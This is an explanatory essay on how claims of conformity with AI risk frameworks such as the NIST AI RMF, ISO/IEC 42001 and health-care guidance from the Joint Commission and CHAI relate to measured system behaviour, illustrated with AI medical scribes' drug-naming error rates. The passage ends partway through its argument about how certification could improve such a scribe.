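# Claims of conformity with AI risk frameworks and the measured behaviour of AI systems

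## What a conformity claim says and what it leaves out

Companies that sell or use artificial intelligence (AI) often state that they follow a risk framework, a published document that sets out how an organisation should find, assess and handle the risks of AI. These frameworks usually do not specify how well a particular system must perform. A statement that a company follows one is called a conformity claim. It may concern a whole organisation or a single product, and buyers often take it as evidence that the product is safe.

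A typical case is the *AI Risk Management Framework* of RXNT, a health-software vendor. This short document, last updated in June 2025, covers one tool that captures the conversation between clinician and patient and another that summarises the visit. RXNT writes that its framework "aligns with the NIST AI Risk Management Framework", a voluntary document from a US government agency, but nobody else vouches for this. A clinic can learn from the document that RXNT has considered the risks of inaccurate transcripts, invented content ("hallucinations"), omissions and complacency among users, and has divided responsibility among its legal, engineering, operations and clinical teams. RXNT also states that it defines "quantitative benchmarks" for accuracy, but it prints neither the benchmarks nor any results, so the clinic cannot tell whether the tools get one note in ten wrong or one in ten thousand.

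A conformity claim leaves out the system's failure rate, which is the share of uses in which the system makes a defined error, given with its uncertainty. For an AI scribe, which is software that drafts the medical note from a recorded visit, one failure rate is the share of notes that name the wrong drug. Suppose reviewers compare 1,000 notes with the recordings and find the wrong drug in 12 of them (the figures are invented). The failure rate is 1.2 percent, and with a sample of that size the true rate could be roughly 0.7 to 2.1 percent. The figure applies to the version, the kind of clinic and the patients in the sample, and may be quite different elsewhere. Results like this, which come from observing what a system does in tests or in use under stated conditions, are behavioural evidence. Some errors are to be expected, so it is useful to know which ones occur and how often. Slides that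 the National Academies posted cite a study of several vendors in which all six AI scribes made errors.

Does conformity with a framework predict how a system behaves, so that a buyer who knows only about the claim can expect fewer wrong drugs? What practices would link claims of conformity to the system's behaviour?

### The bodies behind the documents

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Department of Commerce, released its AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) in January 2023. Congress had directed it to develop a voluntary framework with the private and public sectors. NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023) calls the framework "non-sector-specific, and use-case agnostic", so a bank, a hospital and a chatbot company all work from the same text. The framework's four core functions are govern, map, measure and manage. NIST says organisations may use as many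 or as few of the suggestions in its companion Playbook as apply to them.

Modulos' *NIST AI RMF*, a vendor's guide to the framework, states that NIST offers no attestation for organisations or products, and that anyone who advertises "NIST AI RMF certification" is referring to private training certificates. NIST is also revising the framework. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. A claim of alignment should therefore name the version, as RXNT's does.

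American health care has its own guidance. Clinicians founded the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a nonprofit unrelated to the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a Berkeley research centre with the same initials. AONL's *Joint Commission, Coalition for Health AI partner for AI guidance* (2025), a notice from an association of nurse leaders, reports that CHAI had grown to 3,000 members. CHAI's partner, the Joint Commission, is an independent organisation that sets standards for health care providers and accredits them. When the Joint Commission (2025) announced the partnership in June 2025, it spoke of reaching more than 80 percent of the country's health care organisations and programs.

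The two published their first joint guidance that September. The Joint Commission describes it as "an initial, high-level document" on responsible deployment and use. According to *New Joint Commission Guidance on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a summary by the law firm Katten, the guidance directs health care organisations on structures and processes and is not intended to validate the effectiveness of AI tools. CHAI warns in *Ambient AI*, its guide to scribes and similar tools, that controls applied before deployment "do not reliably predict real-world behavior", citing a 2026 report from a programme of the British medicines regulator.

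The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission published ISO/IEC 42001 in 2023. ISO describes it as the first international standard with requirements for an AI management system, open to any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI. In its rules for the bodies that certify to the standard, ISO (2025) defines such a system as the elements of an organisation that establish policies and objectives for AI, together with the processes for achieving them. The standard's requirements therefore apply to an organisation's management system, not to its AI products.

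### What the requirements apply to

RXNT lists the NIST framework as a key reference alongside a federal regulation on health software and HIPAA, the federal health-privacy law. These differ in how far they bind a company. A company must obey a law, and a public authority can enforce it. A standard is voluntary until a contract or a law makes it compulsory, but it consists of requirements, so an assessor can decide whether a company meets them. A framework such as NIST's offers aims and suggestions for a company to choose from.

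A voluntary framework can acquire legal weight. Modulos cites a Texas statute, HB 149, under which alignment with the NIST framework supports a legal defence. ISO/IEC 42001 and the EU AI Act differ in what they cover as well as in legal force. AIQI Consortium's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* explains that the standard deals with an organisation's practices, while the Act deals with individual AI systems and stresses product safety.

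For a buyer, whether a requirement applies to the organisation, a process or the output matters more than whether it is voluntary or compulsory. ISO/IEC 17000 (ISO, 2020) uses the term "object of conformity assessment" for whatever the requirements apply to, which can be an organisation, a process, a product or much else. For an AI scribe, "a named executive answers for AI risk" is a requirement on the organisation. "Engineers test each new version on recorded visits before release" is a requirement on a process. "Fewer than one note in 1,000 names the wrong drug" is a requirement on the output. A vendor could fully satisfy the first two and still ship a scribe that names the wrong drug in one note in 50, because a requirement to test does not set the result that the scribe must achieve.

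A claim of conformity with ISO/IEC 42001 is about a management system, and the extent of that system is flexible. The AIQI Consortium explains that the certified "organisation" can be a single department of a larger company. It adds that a new business that is not yet fully operational may also be able to seek the certificate if it can show evidence of its policies, procedures and governance. Such a business may have no customers yet, and therefore no AI system in use whose behaviour could be measured.

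### Who does the checking

The ISO vocabulary also classifies assessments by who carries them out. In a first-party assessment, the organisation checks itself or its own product. An internal audit run by a hired consultant is still first-party, as long as the consultant acts for the organisation and under its control. A second-party assessment is done by someone with a user's interest in the object, such as a hospital that tests an AI scribe before buying it. A third-party assessment is done by someone who is independent of the provider and has no user interest in the object.

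ISO names the statement that results from an assessment according to which party issues it. A first-party statement is a "declaration", which corresponds to what this field usually calls self-attestation, a conformity claim by the party it concerns, without an outside check. A third-party statement is a certification. ISO has no corresponding term for a second-party statement, perhaps because a buyer who has tested a product seldom needs to say so publicly. ISO cautions that the assurance "does not, of itself, provide contractual or other legal guarantees", whoever issues the statement.

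ISO defines accreditation as formal recognition by an independent body that a certification body works according to international standards. ISO issues no certificates itself. Certification bodies can issue them without being accredited, and ISO notes that an unaccredited one may still be reputable. Company announcements often confuse accreditation with certification. Workday (2025), which sells personnel and finance software, announced that it had "achieved ISO 42001 accreditation", but in ISO's terms it had earned a certification.

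### The ladder of claims

These distinctions let a reader rank conformity claims by strength. The weakest are statements that a company's work is "informed by" a framework or by general principles. A firmer verb does not necessarily make a claim stronger. EverHealth, in a public note on its scribe, writes that it "aligns with ONC transparency and responsible AI principles" (ONC is the federal office for health information technology). That sounds firmer than "informed by", but the phrase identifies no document or version against which anyone could check the claim. A reader may infer that the company knows such principles exist and wants customers to associate it with them.

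Self-declared alignment with a named document is a stronger claim, and RXNT's statement is an example. The reader may infer that the company has compared its practices with the document, or is at least willing to say so in public. The claim also gives buyers something specific to ask about. RXNT states that it re-evaluates its tools whenever the algorithm, data or context of use changes, so a clinic can request the latest evaluation, though it is relying on RXNT's word until it has seen one.

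The next type of claim rests on an assessment by an outside firm that no accreditation body supervises for that purpose. Workday, in addition to its ISO certificate, obtained an attestation from the assessment firm Coalfire that its programme aligns with the NIST framework. Coalfire's managing principal said that Workday had explained the design of the programme and provided "clear documentation and evidence to substantiate its AI risk practices". Dayforce's *Trustworthy AI* (2026) reports that Dayforce, which also makes personnel software, has both an ISO 42001 certificate and a NIST attestation. A reader may infer that the programme exists beyond marketing material and that somebody independent has looked at the records. NIST issues no attestation of its own, so the assessor has to decide what counts as alignment, and a buyer would need the assessor's criteria and full report to judge how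 demanding the assessment was.

The Joint Commission's certificate for the Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare, launched in June 2026, probably belongs near this point too. The Joint Commission set out to develop the scheme with CHAI and awards the certificate itself, which ISO's vocabulary allows. The certificate goes to health care providers that use AI, not to the vendors. Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), a New Jersey hospital network, announced in July that it was the first health system to earn it. The reviewers looked at governance, privacy safeguards, processes for reducing risk and bias, monitoring processes, information for patients, and staff training, all of which concern the organisation or its processes. Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations* reported that the programme does not validate or certify individual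 tools. A patient can infer from the certificate that the hospital has a system for monitoring its AI scribes, but not that the scribes are accurate.

Accredited certification of a management system is stronger still, mainly because an accreditation body oversees the certifier. ISO's rules for bodies that certify to ISO/IEC 42001 require them to have technical competence in AI and forbid them to advise a client on its AI management system or carry out its internal audits. Net Health (2026), a clinical software vendor, provides a fairly complete example. Its June 2026 announcement names the certifier (A-LIGN), the accreditation body (ANAB), the products in scope, including the wound-care tools Tissue Analytics and WoundExpert, and the certificate's expiry date, May 19, 2029. A-LIGN will conduct surveillance audits before then. A reader may infer that a supervised outside auditor found the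 required policies and processes in place, and that Net Health risks losing the certificate if it lets them lapse.

Net Health accurately limits its claim to "independently audited proof" of how the company governs the AI in clients' workflows. The announcement contains no error rate for any of the products. According to the announcement, a clinician must review and approve every AI output before it enters the medical record. That is a sensible control, but how much it protects patients depends on how many wrong drugs the clinicians catch, which also has to be measured. ISO's insurance rule for certifiers is similarly limited. It requires cover for damage from breaches of organisational obligations under the standard, and ISO adds that "this is not product liability".

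From self-declaration up to this point, the checker has become more independent and more closely supervised, but what is checked is still the organisation and its processes. Public discussion of certification often assumes that the AI system itself is checked. NTIA's *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), part of a report on AI accountability from another agency of the Commerce Department, argued that those who release AI systems should be responsible for proving that the systems "perform as claimed". It quoted a definition of certification as an independent body's statement that a *system* has met criteria set in advance. Neither Net Health's certificate nor Hackensack Meridian's would meet that definition if "system" means the software.

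Some certificates show that a product has met a performance threshold. Such certificates have existed for years in biometrics, the recognition of people by face, fingerprint or voice. *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025) sets the limits for certification by the FIDO Alliance, an industry association for secure login. At BioLevel 2, a reader built into a login device must accept the wrong person in fewer than 1 in 10,000 transactions and reject the right person in fewer than 7 in 100. A FIDO-accredited laboratory tests the product on human subjects, with the vendor's settings fixed throughout. The product passes only if the upper end of an 80 percent confidence interval for its error rate, a range that allows for chance in the sample, is also below the limit. For FIDO's newer certificate in remote face verification, Biometric Update's *FIDO Alliance launches comprehensive selfie biometric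 IDV certification program* reports a minimum of 10,000 test verifications.

From a FIDO biometric certificate, a buyer can infer that the product, set up as it was in the test, stayed under a stated error rate with people like the test subjects. At BioLevel 1, the laboratory confirms only that false accepts stay below 1 in 100. The figure of 1 in 10,000 rests on the vendor's own data, which the laboratory checks for proper form and for consistency with its own results. A single certificate can therefore combine a tested number with a self-attested one. The false accept rate also covers only impostors who present their own face or finger and make no effort to deceive. The FIDO Alliance states that the rate gives no information about dedicated attacks, and it tests fake faces and fingers separately.

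CHAI has not set a threshold for AI scribes, but its *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework* lists metrics with benchmark values from the literature. It describes these values as reference points, "not universal pass/fail cut points". CHAI reasonably argues that performance varies with the care setting, specialty, workflow and patients, so each organisation should calibrate its thresholds to a local baseline. A clinic therefore has to get the number of wrong drugs from the vendor's test results or from its own count.

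## What the frameworks ask for and what would satisfy them

A scribe vendor can be aligned with the NIST framework without counting the drugs its scribe records wrongly or keeping that count below a limit, though a clinic may assume the vendor has done both. The wording of the framework's central part, which NIST reproduces in *AI RMF Core* (2023), requires neither.

NIST divides the four functions into 72 numbered subcategories, each describing a condition that the user should bring about. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026), a comparison of the framework with ISO/IEC 42001 and the EU AI Act, calls this approach "outcome-based rather than prescriptive", though most of the outcomes are conditions inside the organisation, such as clear roles or a completed assessment. About half of the subcategories call for the user to document something, and none contains a figure that a system has to reach.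 Users may also choose which subcategories to adopt, since NIST states that the actions "do not constitute a checklist". The framework does not prohibit a vendor that has adopted only ten subcategories from claiming alignment with it.

### Govern, Map, Measure and Manage

Govern concerns the organisation as a whole. Under GOVERN 2.1, an organisation documents who does what in managing AI risk and makes this clear to its staff. A chart of responsibilities and a record of a staff briefing would satisfy it. Under GOVERN 2.3, executives take responsibility for decisions about AI risk, which the minutes of a board meeting could show. These documents matter to a clinic mainly because they make someone at the vendor responsible for dealing with a scribe's mistakes. They do not limit what the scribe may write in a medical note.

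Map covers a particular system and its setting. Under MAP 3.3, the framework's user specifies the scope of application. A vendor could do this in a one-page statement that the scribe is for adult outpatient visits in English, and would not have to say how often the scribe may make mistakes in those visits. MAP 5.1 comes closer to calling for a number, because it concerns the likelihood and magnitude of each identified impact. However, NIST lets the user base the estimate on past uses of similar systems, public incident reports or outside feedback, so a vendor could write the estimate without testing its own product.

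The full text of MAP 1.5 is "Organizational risk tolerances are determined and documented." The vendor's risk committee would satisfy it by writing a memo that it accepts one wrong drug in 1,000 notes, or one in 20, or merely that the company's tolerance for clinical errors is "low".

A buyer would expect to find the failure rate under Measure. MEASURE 1.1 has the user select metrics for the risks it identified under Map, starting with the most significant. The subcategory allows for risks "that will not – or cannot – be measured", provided that the user documents them properly. A vendor could therefore satisfy it by writing that it has not measured how often its scribe names the wrong drug because it deletes the recordings after each visit. In the companion Playbook, NIST's *Measure* suggests that users also justify each decision not to measure, define acceptable limits for performance,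 and plan what to do when the system goes beyond them. This advice is optional, and a vendor that followed all of it would set its own threshold.

There is a good reason to let users record what they have not measured. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), another part of the framework, points out that being unable to measure a risk does not imply that the risk is either high or low. A recorded gap is more useful than no record, and far more useful than an invented number. But allowing these gaps also means that a vendor can be aligned with the framework and have no information about the failure a buyer cares about most.

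Other Measure subcategories do call for behavioural evidence. Under MEASURE 2.3, the user measures performance "qualitatively or quantitatively" and demonstrates it in conditions similar to those of deployment. A comparison of 1,000 notes with their recordings would count, and it seems that a written opinion from three physicians who tried the scribe for a week would too. Under MEASURE 2.4, the user monitors the system's behaviour in production. A vendor that takes both seriously will know roughly how often its scribe is wrong, though the framework does not specify an acceptable error rate.

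MEASURE 2.6 comes closest to setting a limit on behaviour. It calls for a demonstration that the system is safe, that it can fail safely and that its remaining risk "does not exceed the risk tolerance". The organisation sets and records that tolerance itself under MAP 1.5. Suppose two vendors sell identical AI scribes that name the wrong drug in 12 of 1,000 notes. A vendor with a tolerance of one in 1,000 would fail MEASURE 2.6, while a vendor with a tolerance of one in 20 would pass and could more easily claim alignment with the framework.

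Manage covers what the organisation does about the risks it has found. Under MANAGE 1.1, the organisation determines whether the system achieves its purpose and whether deployment should go ahead. A signed release decision would show that it has done this. Under MANAGE 1.3, it plans a response to each high-priority risk, and NIST lists the options as "mitigating, transferring, avoiding, or accepting". Accepting the risk of wrong drugs is therefore a valid response if the vendor documents the decision. MANAGE 2.4 has more practical force because it calls for working mechanisms to switch off a system whose performance is inconsistent with its intended use, although the user still decides when that is the case.

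MANAGE 1.4 may be the most useful item in the Core for a clinic. It calls for organizations using the framework to document the unmitigated risks to buyers and end users. A vendor that claims alignment should be able to provide this document, and a clinic can ask for it by citing the item number.

NIST sets one limit on acceptable risk. If a system is causing severe harm or otherwise presents unacceptable risk, its development and deployment "should cease in a safe manner" until the organisation can manage the risk. This guidance is voluntary and largely leaves the organisation to decide what is unacceptable, but it shows that NIST does not regard every documented risk as tolerable.

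### The Generative AI Profile and the pending revision

AI scribes are generative AI, which produces new text, images or sound. NIST's supplement for such systems, the Generative AI Profile, published as *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), describes twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse, ranging from help with chemical and biological weapons to environmental damage. The one closest to the wrong drug is "confabulation", NIST's term for false content that a system presents with confidence. In NIST's medical example, a confabulated summary of a patient's information leads doctors to the wrong diagnosis. Another risk, "human-AI configuration", includes over-reliance by users, which RXNT's document calls complacency.

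*Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* counts more than 200 suggested actions in the profile, all mapped to the four functions. They are more specific than the Core, but they still allow some risks to go unmeasured. According to myctrl.tools' *Measure 1*, a third-party index of the actions, one of them is to track and document the generative-AI risks "that cannot be measured". The profile also leaves the level of acceptable risk to the user, since NIST defines a profile as an application of the framework based on the user's own requirements, risk tolerance and resources. A vendor that cites the profile therefore has a better list of things that might go wrong with its scribe, but no new limit to meet.

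The profile dates from July 2024, and NIST confined it to risks for which there was empirical evidence at the time. According to the profile, for example, language models gave someone planning a biological attack minimal help beyond ordinary web searches, but the models it describes are now more than two years old. A claim of alignment with the profile is therefore partly a claim about the technology of that period. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* reports that others have proposed a further profile for AI agents, which use tools and act with some autonomy.

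No draft of the revised main framework had appeared by early December 2026, and companies still align with version 1.0. NIST has not updated the Playbook either, because it intends to revise the framework first. The deletions that the White House ordered in July 2025 would most directly affect GOVERN 3, which covers diversity, equity and inclusion in the workforce. They would not change the subcategories on testing, and nothing NIST has announced about the revision suggests that it will add a performance limit. NIST's general page on AI, now titled *Super intelligence*, still lists the framework.

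In April 2026 NIST released a concept note for a framework profile on critical infrastructure. In August it published a draft that bears more directly on measurement, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026). TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation, which the main framework calls for without explaining how to do it. The draft offers a four-stage method for turning an organisation's own objectives into a customised set of tests. If vendors adopt it, buyers may at least get test reports with a similar structure. Each organisation would still set its own objectives and so define what counts as a good result.

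### NIST's promise to evaluate the framework

NIST said at the outset that it would study whether organisations that use the framework end up with better systems. In *Effectiveness of the AI RMF* (2023), a one-page section of the original document, it wrote that evaluations "will be part of future NIST activities" and would include ways to measure "bottom-line improvements" in the trustworthiness of AI systems. NIST's accompanying roadmap lists measuring effectiveness among the top priorities, to be pursued with experts in programme evaluation.

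No such evaluation appears to have been published in the nearly four years since. NIST's 2023 text also lists nine benefits that users of the framework can expect, such as better processes, greater awareness, clearer policies and a stronger culture. The benefit closest to system behaviour is a greater capacity for testing, and the list does not include fewer errors. A vendor that presents alignment with the framework as proof of a safe product is therefore promising more than NIST did.

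The closest thing to the promised evaluation is *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development* (Lane, 2026), a report that an outside economist wrote for NIST. It sketches how one might test whether an AI standard achieves its goals. An evaluator would begin with a feasibility study and set out how the standard is supposed to lead to the result, then take measurements before and after, and compare the affected group with a similar unaffected group. The comparison matters because AI changes so quickly that systems may improve for reasons unrelated to any standard. Lane finds no "formal or shared method" for measuring the impact of standards development on innovation and trust, and says a full method is beyond the paper's scope. The report also deals with standards from bodies such as ISO, so even a finished version of its method would need some adaptation to apply to NIST's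 own framework.

Simons and Broniatowski (2026), in *Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt*, ran a simulation in which they gave the NIST framework to a language model, GPT-5.5, and told it to act as one of four people at a lender, from a senior executive to the owner of the system. The model had to respond to one of three problems, such as an apparent disparity in lending to a protected group. The problem involved either a conventional model that scores loan applications or a language-model assistant that helps staff assess them. Five runs of each combination produced 120 responses, which a language model then scored.

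The simulated staff had little trouble turning the framework into tasks for their own role, but had difficulty getting their work to someone with the authority to make changes. The framework fitted the scoring model better than the assistant, because much of the assistant's risk lies in how people use and rely on it. The same is true of an AI scribe. Simons and Broniatowski judged risk reduction plausible only where the work was useful to the organisation and the framework fully fitted the system, and even then not always. They do not claim to predict how real staff would behave. Because a language model both wrote and graded the answers, the study is best read as a source of hypotheses about where adoption fails. It provides no evidence on whether any actual system became safer.

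### ISO/IEC 42001 and its certificate

The requirements of ISO/IEC 42001 are in clauses 4 to 10, and the page lengths in the table of contents (ISO/IEC, 2023) give a fair idea of their weight. Less than one of the roughly twelve pages covers monitoring, measurement, analysis and evaluation.

A scribe vendor that complied would produce roughly these records. Clause 4, on the organisation's context, leads to a statement of what the management system covers. Clause 5 requires the leadership to set an AI policy and assign responsibilities. Under clause 6 the vendor plans how it will assess and treat AI risks, and how it will assess the impact of its AI systems, for example on patients. Clause 7 covers resources, competence and documentation, for which an auditor would look at items such as training records. Under clause 8 the vendor carries out the planned assessments. Under clause 9 it monitors,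 runs internal audits and has management review the results, and under clause 10 it corrects what it finds wrong.

Whether this limits the scribe's behaviour depends on the vendor's criteria. The standard can usefully hold a company to its own limit, but it does not supply one. Under clause 9, the organisation decides what it needs to monitor and measure, and how. Clause 10 then requires it to act on a "nonconformity", which means a failure to fulfil a requirement. If the vendor's own release criteria allow one wrong drug in 1,000 notes, a rate of 12 in 1,000 is a nonconformity, and the vendor must find the cause and deal with it. If the vendor has no such criterion, it may never record the same rate as a problem in its management system.

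Annex A lists controls, which are specific measures for dealing with AI risks. Ami Mohandas, in a blog post for the professional association Women in CyberSecurity, counts 38 of them under nine objectives. They cover subjects such as impact assessment, the life cycle of AI systems, data, and relations with suppliers. Under the control on verification and validation, the organisation defines and documents how it will test its AI systems and by what criteria. Mohandas explains that an organisation need not implement every control, but must justify each inclusion and exclusion in a statement of applicability. Two certified vendors may have adopted different controls, so a buyer who wants to know what a certificate covers should ask for this statement as well.

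NIST has published a table that matches its subcategories to clauses in the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001. For example, GOVERN 1.3, which covers deciding how much risk management the organisation needs, corresponds to the ISO clauses on risk assessment and treatment. The overlap helps explain why companies such as Workday and Dayforce claim conformity with both. Much of the same paperwork may support both claims, so a buyer should not count them as independent evidence.

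The certificate runs for three years, with a surveillance audit every year, according to *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 (AI Management System)*, an unsigned online summary. The expiry date on Net Health's certificate is consistent with a three-year term. The organisation then needs a new full audit. A scribe may go through many versions in three years, and even the annual audit checks whether the vendor followed its procedure for changes, not whether the latest version writes better notes than the one before.

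ISO published its rules for certifiers, ISO/IEC 42006, in July 2025. They add to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general rules for bodies that certify management systems. *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025), a page from the British standards body BSI, explains that certifiers' staff need specific competence criteria because this is "a new certification market". Companies could obtain certificates for a year and a half before these rules existed, so a certificate's date and the accreditation behind it are both worth checking. An auditor who follows the new rules should understand what a validation report for a scribe ought to contain, but the rules do not require the auditor to test the scribe.

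### The guidance for health care

Documents written for a single sector could in principle be more specific, since they do not have to serve both banks and hospitals. The guidance that the Joint Commission and CHAI published in September 2025 has seven elements: policies and governance structures; patient privacy and transparency; data security and data use protections; ongoing quality monitoring; voluntary, blinded reporting of safety-related events; risk and bias assessment; and education and training.

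Paperwork would satisfy several of these. A hospital can show governance with the charter of an AI committee, transparency with a notice to patients, and training with attendance records. In blinded reporting, a hospital reports incidents to an independent body that conceals the hospital's identity. One such incident would be a wrong drug in an AI scribe's note that ended up in a prescription. These reports could gradually build a record of how AI tools fail in practice, but they would not yield a failure rate, because reporting is voluntary and nobody counts the uses that went well.

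Quality monitoring is the element most concerned with behaviour. Before buying, a hospital should ask the vendor how it tested the tool and whether the test data resemble the hospital's own patients. It should also seek local validation, which means testing the tool on its own data, users and workflow, before and during use. After deployment it should keep checking, and check tools that influence clinical decisions more closely than those that do clerical work. NIST makes the same point more generally in its Playbook, where it describes current AI systems as "brittle" and writes that "a reliance on local evaluations will be necessary". For a scribe, a hospital could satisfy this element by having clinicians compare a sample of notes with the recordings every month. The guidance leaves the hospital to decide how large the sample should be and what result should make it stop using the tool.

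CHAI's model card is a template in which a vendor describes one product, including its intended use, the patients it is for, its known risks and limitations, and how the vendor tested it. It has sections for results on usefulness, fairness and safety, with room to describe the test data. A vendor could therefore report that its AI scribe named the wrong drug in 12 of 1,000 notes, and say where the notes came from. That would be more useful to a clinic than any of the organisational documents above. However, the vendor chooses the metrics and fills in the card itself, so the results are self-attested unless someone else has checked them.

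When the Joint Commission and CHAI issued the guidance, they announced that playbooks to help hospitals apply it would come next, followed by a voluntary certificate. Hackensack Meridian was the first to earn this certificate. A certified hospital's monitoring results stay inside the hospital unless it publishes them. Researchers have long studied whether accredited hospitals have better patient outcomes, but the AI certificate is too new for any such study.

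URAC, an American nonprofit that accredits health plans, pharmacies and other health care organisations, launched an accreditation for health care AI in 2025, with separate tracks for organisations that use AI and those that develop it. A scribe vendor can therefore apply to URAC, though it cannot apply for the Joint Commission's certificate. URAC's reviewers still assess the organisation and its practices rather than the AI's output.

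The American College of Radiology (ACR) runs a narrower programme, ARCH-AI, started in 2024 to recognise radiology facilities that manage AI well. A facility needs a governance group, an inventory of its algorithms and a process for monitoring how they perform. The college also runs a registry, Assess-AI, which collects the output of imaging algorithms in daily use and compares it with the radiologists' reports. A facility can see how often an algorithm and its radiologists disagree, and how this compares with other sites. Disagreement is an imperfect measure, because the radiologist may be wrong or may have followed the algorithm, but it is based on what the software does with real patients, and the monitoring continues after the purchase. This comparison is easier in radiology, where every scan has a report and many algorithms answer a yes-or-no question, than for a scribe's note, which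 has no ready-made comparison.

### Why the frameworks set no thresholds

NIST deliberately left out thresholds. It says its framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance" because acceptable risk depends on the application, the law, the sector and the organisation's priorities, and changes over time. A limit of one error in 1,000 outputs would be needlessly strict for a program that suggests films, might be tolerable for an AI scribe whose notes a clinician reads before signing, and would be alarming in a system that sent prescriptions to the pharmacy without anyone checking them. No single number would suit all three, and a framework that set one would lose most of its users or mislead them.

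Another argument against fixed limits is that AI risk is hard to measure. NIST notes that experts do not yet agree on robust ways to measure it, and that organisations can oversimplify measures or game them. A fixed limit on a poor metric would push vendors to improve their scores and perhaps neglect the patients. For many tasks there is also no good figure for how often people make the same mistake, so it is hard to say what error rate would be an improvement. A limit set in January 2023 would also have had to remain suitable through several generations of AI models by now.

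These arguments are convincing for a general framework but weaker for a document about one kind of product. The FIDO Alliance, for example, can set limits for biometric readers because the task is the same everywhere and the industry agrees on what counts as an error. The arguments also do not justify letting an organisation that uses the framework keep its risk tolerance private. NIST could ask every organisation that claims alignment to publish the limit it chose and the rate it measured. The framework would remain as general, because a film service and a hospital could publish different numbers. NIST has listed guidance on setting reasonable risk tolerances among its priorities, and such guidance would be a step in this direction.

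The omission matters more when a legislature attaches legal consequences to alignment with a framework. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* notes that Colorado's original AI Act recognised both the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 as a basis for a legal defence. The state repealed and replaced the act in 2026. Under such a law, a company could base its defence in court on a document that let the company decide how much harm was acceptable.

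The table compares the instruments by what an assessor looks at and whether anyone has to test the system's output.

| Instrument | What is assessed | By whom | Is system output tested? | Is a threshold set? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI RMF | How an organisation handles AI risk | The organisation itself, or an assessor it hires | Only if the user takes up the subcategories on testing | No; the user sets its own tolerance |
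| NIST Generative AI Profile | The same, for generative AI | The organisation itself, or an assessor it hires | Suggested | No |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | An AI management system | A certification body, subject to ISO/IEC 42006 if accredited | Not by the auditor, who reviews the organisation's own records | No; the organisation sets its own criteria |
| Joint Commission and CHAI guidance | A health care provider's use of AI | The provider itself | Recommended, through local validation and monitoring | No |
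| CHAI model card | One AI product | The vendor that fills it in | The vendor reports its own tests | No |
| Joint Commission certificate | A provider's governance and processes | The Joint Commission | No | No |
| URAC accreditation | An organisation that develops or uses health care AI | URAC | No; reviewers assess the organisation's practices | No |
| ACR's ARCH-AI | A radiology facility's management of AI | The ACR | By the facility; the ACR's registry compares output with radiologists' reports | No |

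## Why conformity and behaviour can come apart

None of these instruments limits how often an AI scribe may name the wrong drug. A clinic could still reasonably treat a vendor's conformity claim as a good sign, because a company that manages risk carefully may well make better software. But to conclude from the claim that the scribe will work well in its own setting, the clinic has to assume that the claim covers the scribe, that the vendor adopted the parts of the framework that concern wrong-drug errors, that the vendor reduced those errors as well as recording them, that the scribe has not changed much since the assessment, and that the clinic will use it as the vendor expected.

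Each of the five assumptions can be fairly safe while the conclusion that depends on all of them is not. If each one holds 90 percent of the time when those before it hold (an invented figure), all five hold only 59 percent of the time. If any assumption fails, the scribe may still be excellent, but the claim of conformity is no longer a reason to believe that it is.

### Where the inference breaks

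The certificate may cover a different part of the company from the one that makes the AI product. A vendor whose billing-software division holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can truthfully display it on a website that also sells an AI scribe. This mismatch is the easiest to find, because a clinic only has to ask for the certificate's scope.

Tailoring is harder to detect from outside. A vendor that adopts NIST's subcategories on roles and policies but leaves out those on measurement can still claim alignment. AI developers have similar freedom when they write their own safety policies. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) examines the document in which OpenAI explains how it tracks dangerous capabilities in its models, and concludes that readers who take such policies at face value miss the difference between what developers claim and what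 they concretely commit to. A clinic can read a vendor's statement in the same way, marking commitments the vendor could break, such as "we compare 500 notes with their recordings before each release", and passing over general assurances such as "we take accuracy seriously".

A vendor may also document a risk without reducing it. Its risk register might list wrong drug names as a medium risk, with an owner and a review date, while the scribe keeps making the error at the same rate. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) gives one possible reason. Practitioners in a workshop rated regulatory requirements for AI by impact and effort. They rated technical documentation and formal risk management as high effort and low impact, and performance evaluation as high in both. The study warns that people who experience compliance as box-ticking will treat it that way. The workshop recorded opinions and did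 not measure any system, but it suggests that some of the people who produce these documents doubt that the documents improve the product.

The scribe may have changed since the assessment. Many vendors build on another company's language model, and when that company replaces the model, the scribe may start making different mistakes even if the vendor has changed nothing. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) addresses this problem for software that influences important decisions about people, such as hiring or lending. It will require developers to notify their customers of any "material update", including changes to model parameters or default settings that are likely to affect performance. The act largely exempts health care providers and their contractors, so a clinic would need to get the same commitment in its contract.

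Finally, the vendor may have tested the scribe on adult visits in English, while the clinic uses it for children or for visits with an interpreter. The way the clinic uses the scribe can also change slowly. A vendor may assume that clinicians read every note before signing it, and in the first month they probably do. After half a year without a serious mistake, busy clinicians may only skim the notes. The software's error rate would be the same, but more wrong drugs would reach the medical record.

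### How governance could improve behaviour

A framework can still prompt a company to test its systems, which can lead to fixes. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), which draws on experience of auditing AI systems, calls governance "the primary failure mode in real incidents". It argues that when systems discriminate, it is usually because no process required a fairness check before release, and that the bias itself could have been dealt with.

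Seeking a certificate could lead a vendor to improve its AI medical scribe even if the auditor never tests the scribe. Suppose a vendor applies for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and realises, while preparing for the audit, that nobody has ever compared the scribe's notes with the recordings. The vendor compares them and finds the wrong drug in 12 of 1,000 notes. Most of the errors involve drugs with similar names, so the engineers add a check against the patient's medication list. The next comparison finds three notes with the wrong drug.

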